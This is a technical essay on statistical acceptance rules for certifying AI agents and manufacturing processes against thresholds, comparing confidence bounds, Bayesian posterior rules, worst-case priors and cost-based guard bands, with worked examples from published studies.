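Liu and Kott calculated the coverage of one-sided 95% lower bounds for samples of 30, across all true rates. Wilson's bound had too much coverage at high rates and too little at low ones. The normal approximation had a larger bias in the opposite direction. The exact bound's coverage never fell below 95%. The coverage of the Jeffreys bound, which Brown and colleagues had recommended for two-sided use, dropped sharply in places near both ends of the range.

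Wilson's method is therefore a reasonable choice for a 90% threshold, but a worse one for a low threshold, such as a requirement that an agent solve at least 10% of very hard problems. With 50 problems, Wilson's method accepts an agent with 9 successes, and an agent whose true success rate is just below 10% reaches that score 5.8% of the time. The exact method requires 10 successes, which lowers the rate to 2.5%.

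In 2004, the statistician Tony Cai derived a bound specifically for one-sided use. It corrects for skewness by moving the centre of the calculation towards one half and adjusting the estimated variance. Liu and Kott found that Cai's bound and a similar one of their own had the best overall balance, with coverage close to 95% almost everywhere and bounds not much lower than necessary. On the 50-task example, Cai's formula gives bounds of 89.3% for 48 successes and 92.3% for 49, so it also requires 49.

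The exceptions to "almost everywhere" include some of the thresholds that matter most for certification. With samples of 30, the coverage of Cai's bound drops below 90% for true rates just under 93.5%. If the threshold were 93%, the rule would accept a perfect score on 30 tasks, which an agent just below the threshold achieves 11% of the time. The exact method would reject every agent, because even a perfect score gives a bound of only 90.5%. To avoid this problem with high thresholds and small tests, the evaluator can use the exact bound or calculate the false acceptance rate at the threshold from the binomial distribution. That calculation takes one line of code and works for any rule that sets a minimum number of successes.

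### A clinical agent that cleared the threshold but not the bound

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to AI agents that audit hospital records. They gave each agent a patient's record and a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes, no, that data were missing, or that the case was medically ambiguous, and it had to state how confident it was.

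The researchers certified the combination of agent and human reviewer, not the agent alone. If the agent's confidence reached a cut-off, its answer stood; otherwise the case was referred to a clinician. No clinician reviewed these cases, so the researchers assumed human review would be correct 90% of the time. They required a success rate of at least 76% for the combined system.

They tested 16 agents on 750 cases and randomly split the cases in half. On the first 375, they chose the confidence cut-off for each agent that sent the fewest cases to review while keeping the estimated success rate at least 81%. The extra five points allowed for sampling error and for the upward bias from picking the best-looking cut-off. They then fixed each cut-off and calculated the bound on the other 375 cases.

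The agent running the model GLM-5.2 shows how the calculation works. Its published percentages correspond to the following counts:

1. The agent was confident enough to keep 334 of the 375 cases and sent 41 to review. It answered 249 of the 334 correctly, or 74.6%.
2. The estimated success rate of the combined system is (249 + 0.9 × 41)/375, or 76.2%.
3. The exact 95% lower bound for 249 successes out of 334 is 70.3%. Putting this in place of the agent's measured 74.6% gives a combined bound of 72.5%.

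The confidence bound rule rejected this system, although the plain threshold rule would have accepted it, since 76.2% is above 76%. Better reviewers would not have changed the decision, because even perfect review of 41 cases would raise the lower bound only to 73.6%.

The other 15 agents qualified, though not all for the same reason.

| Model | Cases sent to review | Estimated success | 95% lower bound | Qualified |
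|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Yes |

Gemini-3.1-Pro met the 81% requirement only by sending every case to a human. Its 90% accuracy is therefore the assumed accuracy of the reviewers, and Chatrath and colleagues do not count this as a deployment. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8% on the first half of the cases. Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong.

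The assumed accuracy of reviewers matters a great deal for agents near the qualifying line. With its chosen cut-off, GPT-5.6-Luna qualifies only if reviewers are right at least 89.0% of the time, just below the assumed 90%, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify at 67.7%. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with other assumed accuracies, GPT-5.6-Luna qualified at 80% and 90% but failed at 85%. At 80%, the procedure produced a stricter cut-off, which sent 56% of cases to review. At 85%, the cut-off was the same as at 90%, and the less accurate reviewers pulled the bound below 76%. The 95% confidence covers only the agent's answers, so a hospital would have to measure its reviewers' accuracy before relying on any of these results.

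The published bounds also treat the share of cases the agent sends to review as fixed, although the paper's method calls for allowing for chance variation in that share. The difference is small here. On a normal approximation, including this variation would lower GPT-5.6-Luna's bound, the lowest of any qualifying agent, by about a tenth of a percentage point, to 76.3%.

The experiment also shows roughly how far above the success requirement a developer must aim. The researchers repeated the procedure for 31 requirements, which gave 496 combinations of agent and requirement. When they chose cut-offs with the extra five points, 95% of the combinations qualified on the second half of the cases, compared with 46% when they aimed only for the requirement. GLM-5.2 would have needed at least 7.5 extra points to qualify at 76%, and clinicians would then have had to review 32% of its cases instead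 of 11%.

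## The probability rule

The confidence bound rule limits how often bad agents pass. The probability rule instead uses the posterior probability that this particular agent meets the threshold, and it accepts the agent if

P(p ≥ p₀ | data) ≥ 1 − α,

where p is again the agent's true capability and p₀ is the threshold. The tolerated error α is usually 5% here too, but it now limits the probability, given the results, that an agent which passes is bad.

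### Updating a prior with test results

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density at each value of p is proportional to the prior density times the probability of the observed results given p. For x successes in n independent tasks, that probability is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Evaluators often choose a Beta prior because it makes the multiplication easy. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, so the posterior after x successes and n − x failures is Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

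The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all success rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After 48 successes in 50 tasks it becomes Beta(49, 3), which gives an 89.6% probability that the success rate is at least 90%, so the agent fails. After 49 successes that probability is 96.9%, and the agent passes. In this example the rule has the same pass mark as the exact confidence bound.

The prior can also describe a real pool of candidates. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, half had a true capability just below 90% and half had 95%. An evaluator who knows this can use the pool as the prior, and an agent from it that solves 49 tasks has an 88% probability of being good. If 900 of the 1,000 are bad, the probability for the same score is 44%. In both cases, the confidence bound rule accepts the agent and the probability rule rejects it. The probability rule would reject even an agent with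 a perfect score, whose probability of being good is 94% in the first pool and 62% in the second.

### Three probabilities that share a name

People use "the probability that the system meets the threshold" for at least three quantities, and the table gives three for the running example. The second column is the posterior probability under a uniform prior. The third is a bootstrap frequency, the share of resamples of the 50 results that contain at least 45 successes. The fourth is the chance, under the same prior, that the agent would score at least 45 on a fresh test of 50 tasks.

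| Successes out of 50 | True capability is at least 90% | Resample scores 45 or more | New test scores 45 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 40.2% | 61.6% | 51.4% |
| 47 | 76.4% | 92.2% | 76.6% |
| 48 | 89.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| 49 | 96.9% | over 99.9% | 94.7% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 100% | 98.7% |

An evaluator who requires 95% would set the pass mark at 49 with the posterior probability, 48 with the bootstrap and 50 with the new test.

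Only the posterior probability measures how likely it is that the agent is good enough. In their second paper, on risk-calibrated approval, Jiang and Yang approve a factory process if the posterior probability that its true Cpk is below the threshold is at most α. They calculate this probability from a normal curve centred on the measured Cpk. They interpret the curve either as a posterior from an uninformative prior or as a "confidence distribution", which summarises confidence bounds at every level without a prior. The numbers are the same under both interpretations, but they are probabilities about this particular process only under the first.

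The probability rule in Jiang and Yang's first paper requires at least a 95% chance that a new estimate of Cpk reaches the threshold. That chance depends on the true Cpk, which is unknown, so an engineer must substitute a value for it before applying the rule to a sample. The rule is more useful for planning. For example, a developer who believes that an agent's true capability is 95% can work out that it will score 45 or more in 96% of tests. But this is a prediction about passing the plain threshold rule, and an agent can be likely to pass that rule again without being likely to meet the threshold. With 45 successes, the chance of another pass is 51%, while the probability that the agent meets the threshold is 40%.

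The bootstrap frequency measures how stable a verdict is, which is how Jiang and Yang used it in their first paper. Their second paper also uses it in place of the posterior probability when measurements are not normally distributed. In small pass/fail tests, it has the same faults as the normal approximation. A perfect score on three tasks gives a frequency of 100%, and with the pass mark of 48 in the running example, 11.2% of agents just below the threshold pass.

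Jiang and Yang's published figures do not show that the bootstrap controls the failure probability better than the normal approximation when measurements are skewed, although the paper reports that it does. In a simulation with 32 lognormal measurements, the plain rule accepted the process 99.0% of the time, the normal approximation 94.5% and the bootstrap 91.3%. The accompanying penalty figures count 10 for every acceptance and 1 for every rejection, as if both decisions were wrong for the same process, so a rule that always rejected would have had the lowest penalty.

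### The confidence bound as a probability rule

The two conservative rules have an exact link. For pass/fail results, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) confidence bound rule is the probability rule with a Beta(0, 1) prior:

1. The exact bound L for x successes is the capability at which an agent would score x or better with probability α.
2. By a standard identity, the chance of scoring x or better at capability p equals the area of the Beta(x, n − x + 1) curve below p.
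3. L is therefore at or above the threshold exactly when no more than α of that curve's area is below the threshold.
4. Beta(x, n − x + 1) is the posterior that a Beta(0, 1) prior gives after x successes and n − x failures.

The p-value from the hypothesis test is thus also the posterior probability, under this prior, that the agent falls short. With 49 successes, it is 3.4%. George Casella and Roger Berger showed in 1987 that such agreement is common for one-sided questions. For many classes of prior, the smallest posterior probability of falling short within each class equals the p-value.

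The Beta(0, 1) prior has a density proportional to 1/p, so it concentrates near zero capability and has an infinite total area. The posterior is a proper distribution only after the first success. Few evaluators would defend this prior as a description of an AI agent, but they can still use the exact bound, because its guarantee holds whatever the prior.

The uniform prior is equivalent to Beta(0, 1) plus one success, so a score of x out of n under it gives the same result as x + 1 out of n + 1 under the exact bound. With no failures and a 90% threshold, the exact bound requires 29 successes and the uniform prior requires 28. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found the same difference when calculating how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The two methods differed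 by one mile in about 275 million.

One extra success has little effect at a high threshold. An agent that scores x or better on the first n tasks and then solves one more scores x + 1 or better on n + 1 tasks. The false acceptance rate under a uniform prior is therefore at most α/p₀, or 5.6% at a 90% threshold.

At a low threshold, the extra success can determine whether an agent passes. In the earlier example, an agent must solve at least 10% of very hard problems. A uniform prior treats all success rates as equally likely, so it puts 90% probability on the agent meeting this requirement before testing. One success on one problem raises this to 99%. An agent with a true success rate just under 10% would pass this one-problem test almost one time in ten. It would fail under the confidence bound rule, because the exact lower bound for one success out of one is only 5%.

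### How much the prior can decide

An evaluator with a more favourable prior can accept an agent after very little testing. For example, the Beta(19, 1) prior has a mean of 95% and puts 86% of its probability at or above 90%. An evaluator who starts from this prior needs 10 successes with no failures, compared with 28 under the uniform prior. An agent just below the threshold solves 10 tasks in a row 35% of the time, and one with a true capability of 80% does so 11% of the time. With 50 tasks, the same prior lowers the pass mark only from 49 to 48.

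An evaluator could arrive at Beta(19, 1) in good faith by starting with a uniform prior and adding 18 straight successes by an earlier version of the agent. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of borrowing for language models. Its method can use results from an older version as the prior for a newer one, or from a base model for a fine-tuned one, and it gives each old result the same weight as a new one. The method is meant to rank models with fewer runs, where a misleading prior might put two models in the wrong order. In certification, a misleading prior could lead the evaluator to pass an agent that is worse than the previous version.

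The default prior used by Hariri and colleagues also shows why a method that ranks models well may be unsuitable for checking them against a threshold. They run a model several times on each question and give every question its own uniform prior, and they prove that this ranks models in the same order as average accuracy does. But if a model answers every question correctly in a single run, each question's estimated success rate is 2/3, so the model's overall estimate is 67% whether there are 30 questions or 3,000. The model would need eight perfect runs through the whole set to reach 90%. The estimate also covers only the questions in the set, not the wider population of tasks.

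### Replies from hierarchical modelling

A common objection to the probability rule is that the choice of prior is subjective. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, answers that evaluators must state their prior openly, so others can criticise it. It adds that evaluators usually know something before they start, for example that related models tend to score alike, so a uniform prior is often unreasonable. It recommends mildly informative priors, which rule out very little and which the data can easily overturn.

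They also recommend a prior predictive check. The evaluator simulates test results from the prior alone and judges whether they look realistic. With a Beta(19, 1) prior and a test of 50 tasks, 28% of the simulated tests would have perfect scores. If comparable agents rarely solve all 50, the prior gives too much weight to high success rates. The check can reveal a bad prior before testing begins, but several quite different priors may pass it.

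The framework's larger contribution is a way to learn part of the prior from the data. A hierarchical model treats the success rates in different groups of tasks as draws from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution along with the rates. The estimate for a group with few results therefore depends partly on results from the other groups. If an agent fails all three tasks in one category but does well elsewhere, the model estimates its success rate in that category as low, but not zero. Luettgau and colleagues designed the framework for small evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 results.

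Their first worked example is much larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. Averaging over all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is roughly two-thirds, halfway between the two domains' rates. With a threshold of 75%, the system would pass on the first figure and fail on the second. The two figures describe different populations of tasks, so an evaluator has to decide which population the certificate covers before choosing a statistical method.

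The example also uses a strong prior, which is that domains typically differ by about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or 2.5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. The two domains actually differed by about 1.8 on that scale. With thousands of questions, the data easily outweighed the prior. With 20 questions in each domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates most of the way together. Borrowing information between groups helps most in small tests, but small tests also give an evaluator the least evidence that the groups are similar enough to justify it.

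### The worst prior that an assessor can defend

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with the objection differently. The assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level". Many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the claim the least support and accepts the system only if the claim still passes under that prior. Researchers first developed it for software such as nuclear protection systems, where a single failure is unacceptable. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to tests with some failures.

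In the expanded 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues work through the case of a self-driving car. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate, h, of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The developer aims for a rate, ε, that is a hundred times lower. Before road testing, an assessor has confidence θ that the car has reached this goal, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system that can bring it to a safe stop. The claim to prove is only that the car is as safe as a human driver. If it then drives n miles without a fatality, the worst prior takes the following form:

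1. The assessor's belief θ that the car has reached the goal sits at exactly ε. This is the worst rate that still meets the goal, so it makes a clean record as unlikely as possible for a good car.
2. The remaining belief, 1 − θ, sits just above h. This is the best rate that still fails the claim, so it makes a clean record as likely as possible for a bad car.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

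θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − h)ⁿ ].

Setting this to 95% gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln( 19(1 − θ)/θ ) / (h − ε).

The conservative method requires 69 million fatality-free miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%. The classical method requires 275 million, so the conservative method can be more or less demanding, depending on what the assessor believed beforehand. The two methods require about the same mileage when θ is 49%. When θ is 95%, the formula gives zero miles, so the car needs no road test.

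The same calculation works for the running example. Suppose the assessor has some prior confidence that the agent's true capability is at least 98%, and the agent then makes no mistakes.

| Starting point | Straight successes needed to show 90% capability |
|---|---|
| Exact confidence bound, or Beta(0, 1) prior | 29 |
| Uniform prior | 28 |
| Beta(19, 1) prior | 10 |
| Worst prior, 90% sure of at least 98% | 9 |
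| Worst prior, 50% sure of at least 98% | 35 |
| Worst prior, 10% sure of at least 98% | 61 |

The method is conservative about the parts of the prior that the assessor leaves unspecified, but it takes the stated belief as given. A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality, so accepting a car on that record is reasonable only if the assessor's 90% confidence was well founded. A regulator who does not share that confidence should ask for the evidence behind it or for the full 275 million miles without a fatality.

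No amount of driving without failures can support a claim stricter than the developer's goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The method also becomes much more demanding if failures occur. Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a rate of at most 4.12 per billion miles after one fatality requires 1.15 billion miles under a uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the worst prior with θ at 90%.

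This last figure depends heavily on the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is perfect. After a fatality, the worst prior places the belief in a good car at the floor instead of at the goal. A fatality is very unlikely at the floor rate, so it counts strongly against the car being good. Lowering the floor to one in 10¹⁸ miles would add about 1.7 billion miles to the requirement, although nobody could tell the two floors apart by experiment.

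The study also offers a more careful way to borrow results from an earlier version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if 80% sure, about 170 million. That last figure is more than the 69 million it would need if the assessor ignored the old version and had the original 90% confidence in the new one. A longer record for the old version can even increase the requirement, because it is evidence that the old version may be exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. Adding the old successes to the new ones, as in Beta(19, 1), is equivalent to being certain that nothing has changed.

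### A worst case for one question only

A prior that is worst for one question can be optimistic for another, so Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst prior for the expected failure rate to calculate confidence in a bound, or vice versa.

The running example shows how large the mistake can be. An assessor is 50% sure that the agent's capability is at least 98%, and the agent has solved 35 tasks in a row. For the question "is the capability at least 90%?", the worst prior puts the other half of the belief just below 90%, which gives a 95% probability that the agent meets the threshold. For the expected failure rate, the worst prior puts that half at a capability of about 94.5%. This makes the expected failure rate as high as possible, because a much worse agent would be unlikely to solve 35 tasks in a row. But this prior puts all of the belief above 90%, so an assessor who reused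 it for the first question would be 100% sure that the agent meets the threshold.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply the method to another question, the worst-case probability that software will handle a given number of future requests without failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free requests are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumed the worst-case distribution within each range, the requirement rose to between 39,294 and 46,861 requests. Most of this difference came from the smooth shape of the uniform prior, which an assessor could rarely defend in such detail.

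The worst case can also be zero. In their model, this happens whenever the assessor divides the possible failure rates into only two ranges and the software fails at least once. Within the upper range, the worst prior can then place its probability arbitrarily close to a failure rate of 1. Salako and Muhammad argue that the zero correctly reflects how little the assessor has committed to, even if it seems absurd for software that has handled thousands of requests correctly. The assessor can avoid the zero by stating and justifying at least one more range.

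Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a similar collapse in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They consider a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a car's planned movement. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and some logs record a failure without its type. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail doesn't change the number of correct decisions required. After one failure, it can determine whether confidence can recover. Suppose the assessor believes that the monitor's total failure rate cannot be zero, but has no view on either type of failure separately. If the log records a needless intervention, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and no later record can restore it, because a good monitor might be one that never intervenes needlessly. If the log leaves out the type of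 failure, the confidence falls but can recover.

The assessor with the poorer log thus reaches the more favourable conclusion, even though both used the worst prior consistent with their beliefs. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure avoids the collapse. To justify these rates, Salako and Muhammad suggest using tests of comparable systems, which have repeatedly found some errors of both kinds, and formal methods for eliciting expert judgement. If several minimum rates are defensible, they recommend repeating the calculation with each to see whether the conclusion changes.

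## One margin formula, and how the costs of error set it

In large samples, the confidence bound rule and the probability rule become the same rule: accept if the measured score exceeds the threshold by a set number of standard errors. In their second paper, on risk-calibrated approval, Jiang and Yang write this rule for factory processes as

Ĉ ≥ C₀ + k × SE,

where Ĉ is the measured Cpk, C₀ is the threshold, SE is the estimated standard error of Ĉ, and k is a number that the engineer chooses. The margin is k × SE. Setting k to zero gives the plain threshold rule.

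### Why both rules need the same margin

Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. When α is 5%, z is 1.645.

1. The lower confidence bound is Ĉ − z × SE. It is at or above C₀ exactly when Ĉ ≥ C₀ + z × SE.
2. For the probability rule, Jiang and Yang treat the true Cpk as normally distributed around Ĉ with standard deviation SE. The probability that it is below C₀ is then Φ((C₀ − Ĉ)/SE), which is at most α exactly when Ĉ ≥ C₀ + z × SE.

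Both rules therefore set k equal to z, but their guarantees differ. Under the confidence bound rule, a process exactly at the threshold passes with probability Φ(−k), which is 5% when k is 1.645 (and somewhat less if the process is perfectly centred). This holds whatever mix of processes the engineer tests. Under the probability rule, an approved process has at most a 5% chance of being bad, but the formula guarantees this only if the engineer knew nothing useful about the process beforehand.

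The formula also relies on a normal approximation, which is more accurate for some scores than for others. With 32 parts, a threshold of 1.33 and an α of 5%, a process must measure about 1.69 to pass. An off-centre process with a true Cpk of exactly 1.33 passes 5.5% of the time, close to the target. The approximation is much less accurate for the 50-task test, where, as shown earlier, the false acceptance rate is more than twice the target. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, acknowledge that the approximation can fail with small samples or non-normal measurements, and they train a model to correct it.

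### From the cost of errors to the margin

A tolerated error α of 5% is only a convention. Jiang and Yang show how to calculate α from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a false rejection costs 1 and a false acceptance costs λ, and let π be the probability, given the data, that the process is below the threshold.

1. Accepting costs λ if the process is bad and nothing if it is good, so its expected cost is λπ.
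2. Rejecting costs 1 if the process is good and nothing if it is bad, so its expected cost is 1 − π.
3. Accepting is at least as cheap as rejecting when λπ ≤ 1 − π, which means π ≤ 1/(1 + λ).

This is the probability rule with α = 1/(1 + λ). The first three columns of the table come from Jiang and Yang. The other two apply their values to a Cpk threshold of 1.33 with 32 parts, and to the 50-task test with a uniform prior and an exact posterior.

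| Cost ratio λ | Tolerated error α | k | Cpk needed with 32 parts | Successes needed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1.33 | 46 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.842 | 1.49 | 48 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.282 | 1.60 | 49 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 1.69 | 49 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.326 | 1.90 | 50 |

The plain threshold rule therefore suits an engineer for whom both errors are equally bad. An evaluator who uses 5% out of habit acts as if a false acceptance were 19 times as bad as a false rejection. If that ratio is high enough, no score on a small test justifies acceptance. With 50 tasks, an evaluator whose ratio is above about 215 should reject even an agent with a perfect score.

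The costs determine α, but the step from α to k still assumes no prior knowledge. In the earlier pool where 900 of 1,000 agents were bad, an agent with 49 successes has a 56% chance of being bad. If accepting a bad agent costs 19 times as much as rejecting a good one, accepting this agent has an expected cost of 19 × 0.56, or 10.6, while rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.44. The margin formula would accept it, even though the expected cost is 24 times as high.

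### Guard bands in measurement standards

Metrologists, who study measurement, use the same kind of margin to allow for instrument error instead of sampling error. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls this margin a guard band, the gap between the limit on an item's true value and a stricter limit on its measured value. Its width is usually a multiple of the standard uncertainty, which corresponds to the standard error. The guide calls the plain threshold rule "simple acceptance", or "shared risk" because the producer and user share the consequences of wrong decisions.

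ISO 14253-1, the international standard for checking machined parts, specifies a default guard band. Earlier editions used two standard uncertainties, which limits the chance that an accepted part is out of tolerance to 2.3%. The 2017 edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) reproduces, requires a 95% probability that the part is within tolerance. When the tolerance is wide compared with the uncertainty, this requires a guard band of 1.65 standard uncertainties. The change lowered the implied cost ratio from about 43 to 19. According to the standard, the old guard band could make production needlessly expensive. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) records that a review confirmed the edition in 2023, so the new default remains in force.

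Under this standard, measurement uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier must measure a part inside the limit by at least the guard band to prove that it is good, and a customer must measure it outside the limit by at least the guard band to prove that it is bad. If the measurement falls between these points, neither can prove their case.

The margin can also be negative. In one of OIML's examples, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a 100 km/h limit. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. This treats a wrongful ticket as 999 times as bad as letting a speeding driver go.

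A guard band makes the producer reject more good items. OIML describes a factory where 10 of every 100 resistors are out of tolerance. With a guard band of half a standard uncertainty, inspection accepts 83 of the 90 good resistors and one of the 10 bad ones. Most of the reduction in bad resistors comes from the inspection itself. By the guide's formulas, the factory would accept about two bad resistors and reject about four good ones without a guard band. The guard band therefore stops about one more bad resistor and rejects about three more good ones.

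The example also shows the effect of prior knowledge, which ISO 14253-1 leaves out. Given the factory's production record, a resistor that measures exactly at the stricter limit has a 16% chance of being out of tolerance, so the guard band minimises expected cost when accepting a bad resistor costs about 5 times as much as rejecting a good one. Without the record, the chance would be 31% and the ratio about 2.

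The guard band rejects a larger share of good items in OIML's example of a ball-bearing maker. About 42 of every 1,000 bearings wobble too much, and the maker wants to ship no more than one of these. This takes a guard band of 1.3 standard uncertainties, which rejects about 75 good bearings. The guide gives this figure as 75 of every 1,000 bearings that fail inspection, but its formula gives 75 of every 1,000 made. Nearly two-thirds of the rejected bearings are therefore good.

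Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, apply the idea to AI products. Their index is the distance between the average score and the required level, divided by the distance between the average score and the lower end of a 95% bootstrap interval. It is at least 1 when the lower end is at or above the required level. Requiring an index of at least 1 corresponds to a k of about 1.96 and a cost ratio of 39. They tried the index on a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms and on a card-fraud detector that must catch at least 98% of frauds. The index is undefined after a perfect score, because the interval has no width and the denominator is zero.

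### Testing the cost-based rule by simulation

Jiang and Yang simulated centred processes with true Cpk values from 0.80 to 2.00, sample sizes from 20 to 200 and cost ratios from 1 to 100, usually with 10,000 samples for each combination. As the cost ratio rose, the margin rule produced fewer false acceptances and more false rejections, and both changes were largest near the threshold.

Their most striking result is for 32 parts and a stated true Cpk of 1.33. At a cost ratio of 20, the margin rule cut the average cost of errors by 93%, from 8.05 under the plain rule to 0.53. But these figures count every acceptance as an error, which suggests the simulated process was actually just below the threshold.

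A process just above the threshold passes almost as often as one just below it, but the error in that case is rejecting it. The table gives the published costs, and its last two columns give the costs for a process just above the threshold with the same acceptance rates.

| Cost ratio | Just below: plain rule | Just below: margin rule | Just above: plain rule | Just above: margin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
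| 2 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 4.02 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 8.05 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 40.57 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The margin rule has a much lower expected loss for a process just below the threshold and a moderately higher one for a process just above it. At a ratio of 20, its average loss over such borderline processes is lower as long as more than one in 21 of them is below the threshold.

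The margin rule also falsely rejects processes well above the threshold. An off-centre process with a true Cpk of 1.6 makes less than one part per million beyond its nearer limit. With a sample of 32 parts, it passes the plain rule 94% of the time but passes the margin rule for a ratio of 20 only 36% of the time. A factory whose processes are mostly this good could lose money by using the margin, even if a false acceptance costs 20 times as much as a false rejection.

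The lognormal simulation described earlier cannot show that the conservative rules are an improvement, because Jiang and Yang do not state whether the process was above or below the threshold. If it was below, both conservative rules accepted a bad process more than 90% of the time, although the cost ratio of 10 set their tolerated error at 9%. If it was above, the plain rule made the fewest errors.

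### What the 880-dimension study can show

Jiang and Yang also applied the rule to the 880 manufacturing dimensions from their first paper, classing 582 as approximately normal and 298 as non-normal. At a cost ratio of 20, the margin rule rejected 40 of the 291 normal dimensions that the plain rule had accepted, and 25 of the 105 non-normal ones. The reclassified dimensions at this ratio include every accepted normal dimension that measured below about 1.70, although Jiang and Yang describe the reclassified dimensions as close to the threshold.

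The true capabilities are unknown, so Jiang and Yang estimated the cost of errors from π, the calculated probability that a dimension is below the threshold. Each accepted dimension adds λπ to the total, and each rejected one adds 1 − π. For the normal dimensions at λ = 20, the total fell 65%, from 146.2 under the plain rule to 50.9 under the margin rule.

The total was bound to fall, because the margin rule accepts a dimension exactly when λπ ≤ 1 − π, and so always makes the choice that adds less to the total. No other rule can have a lower total, and this would be true even if the values of π were random numbers. A real test would compare the decisions with a large set of new measurements of the same dimensions.

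If the probabilities are accurate, the engineer can work out from the totals what is being given up. Under the plain rule, the total rises by 6.8 each time λ rises by 1, so about 6.8 of the 291 accepted normal dimensions should be bad. Comparing the two rules' totals shows how many of these the margin rule rejects.

| Cost ratio | Normal dimensions newly rejected | Expected to be bad | Expected to be good | Fall in total cost |
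|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5% |
| 5 | 12 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 25% |
| 10 | 24 | 5.4 | 18.6 | 46% |
| 20 | 40 | 6.4 | 33.6 | 65% |
| 50 | 46 | 6.6 | 39.4 | 83% |

At a ratio of 20, the engineer rejects about 34 good dimensions to catch about six bad ones. We can't do the same calculation from the published totals for the non-normal dimensions, because at a ratio of 1 the two rules accept the same 105 dimensions but have slightly different totals.

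### Near misses and disasters

In this cost model, every false acceptance costs the same. Approving a process with a Cpk of 1.32, which makes about 37 parts per million beyond its nearer specification limit, costs as much as approving one with a Cpk of 0.80, which makes about 8,200 parts per million beyond it.

Economists have raised a related objection to fixed error rates. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives the example of a new medical treatment. If the treatment is worse than the existing one, adopting it shortens patients' lives by two-thirds of a year on average, and if it is better, failing to adopt it shortens them by four years. A conventional test allows a 5% chance of the first mistake and a 20% chance of the second. The expected loss, or regret, is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it causes, which here is at most 0.8 years. Swapping the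 two error rates lowers that maximum to 0.2 years. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) repeats the criticism that conventional testing ignores the size of the losses.

A cost ratio works for the medical example because each type of error has a fixed loss. The ratio is one-sixth, so the margin should be negative. A cost ratio cannot describe a loss that grows with the distance from the threshold, such as the one *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) defines for public policies. In that paper, the loss from rejecting a beneficial policy is the benefit it would have brought, and the loss from adopting a harmful one is K times the harm it does.

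The equivalent for an acceptance rule is a penalty of K for each unit by which an accepted system falls short of the threshold, and 1 for each unit by which a rejected system exceeds it. Under the same normal approximation, K = 19 gives a margin of 1.14 standard errors, compared with 1.645 when every false acceptance carries the same penalty. With 32 parts, this lowers the required Cpk from 1.69 to 1.56. The margin is smaller because a bad process that measures well above the threshold is probably only slightly below it, while rejecting a good process could waste a large surplus.

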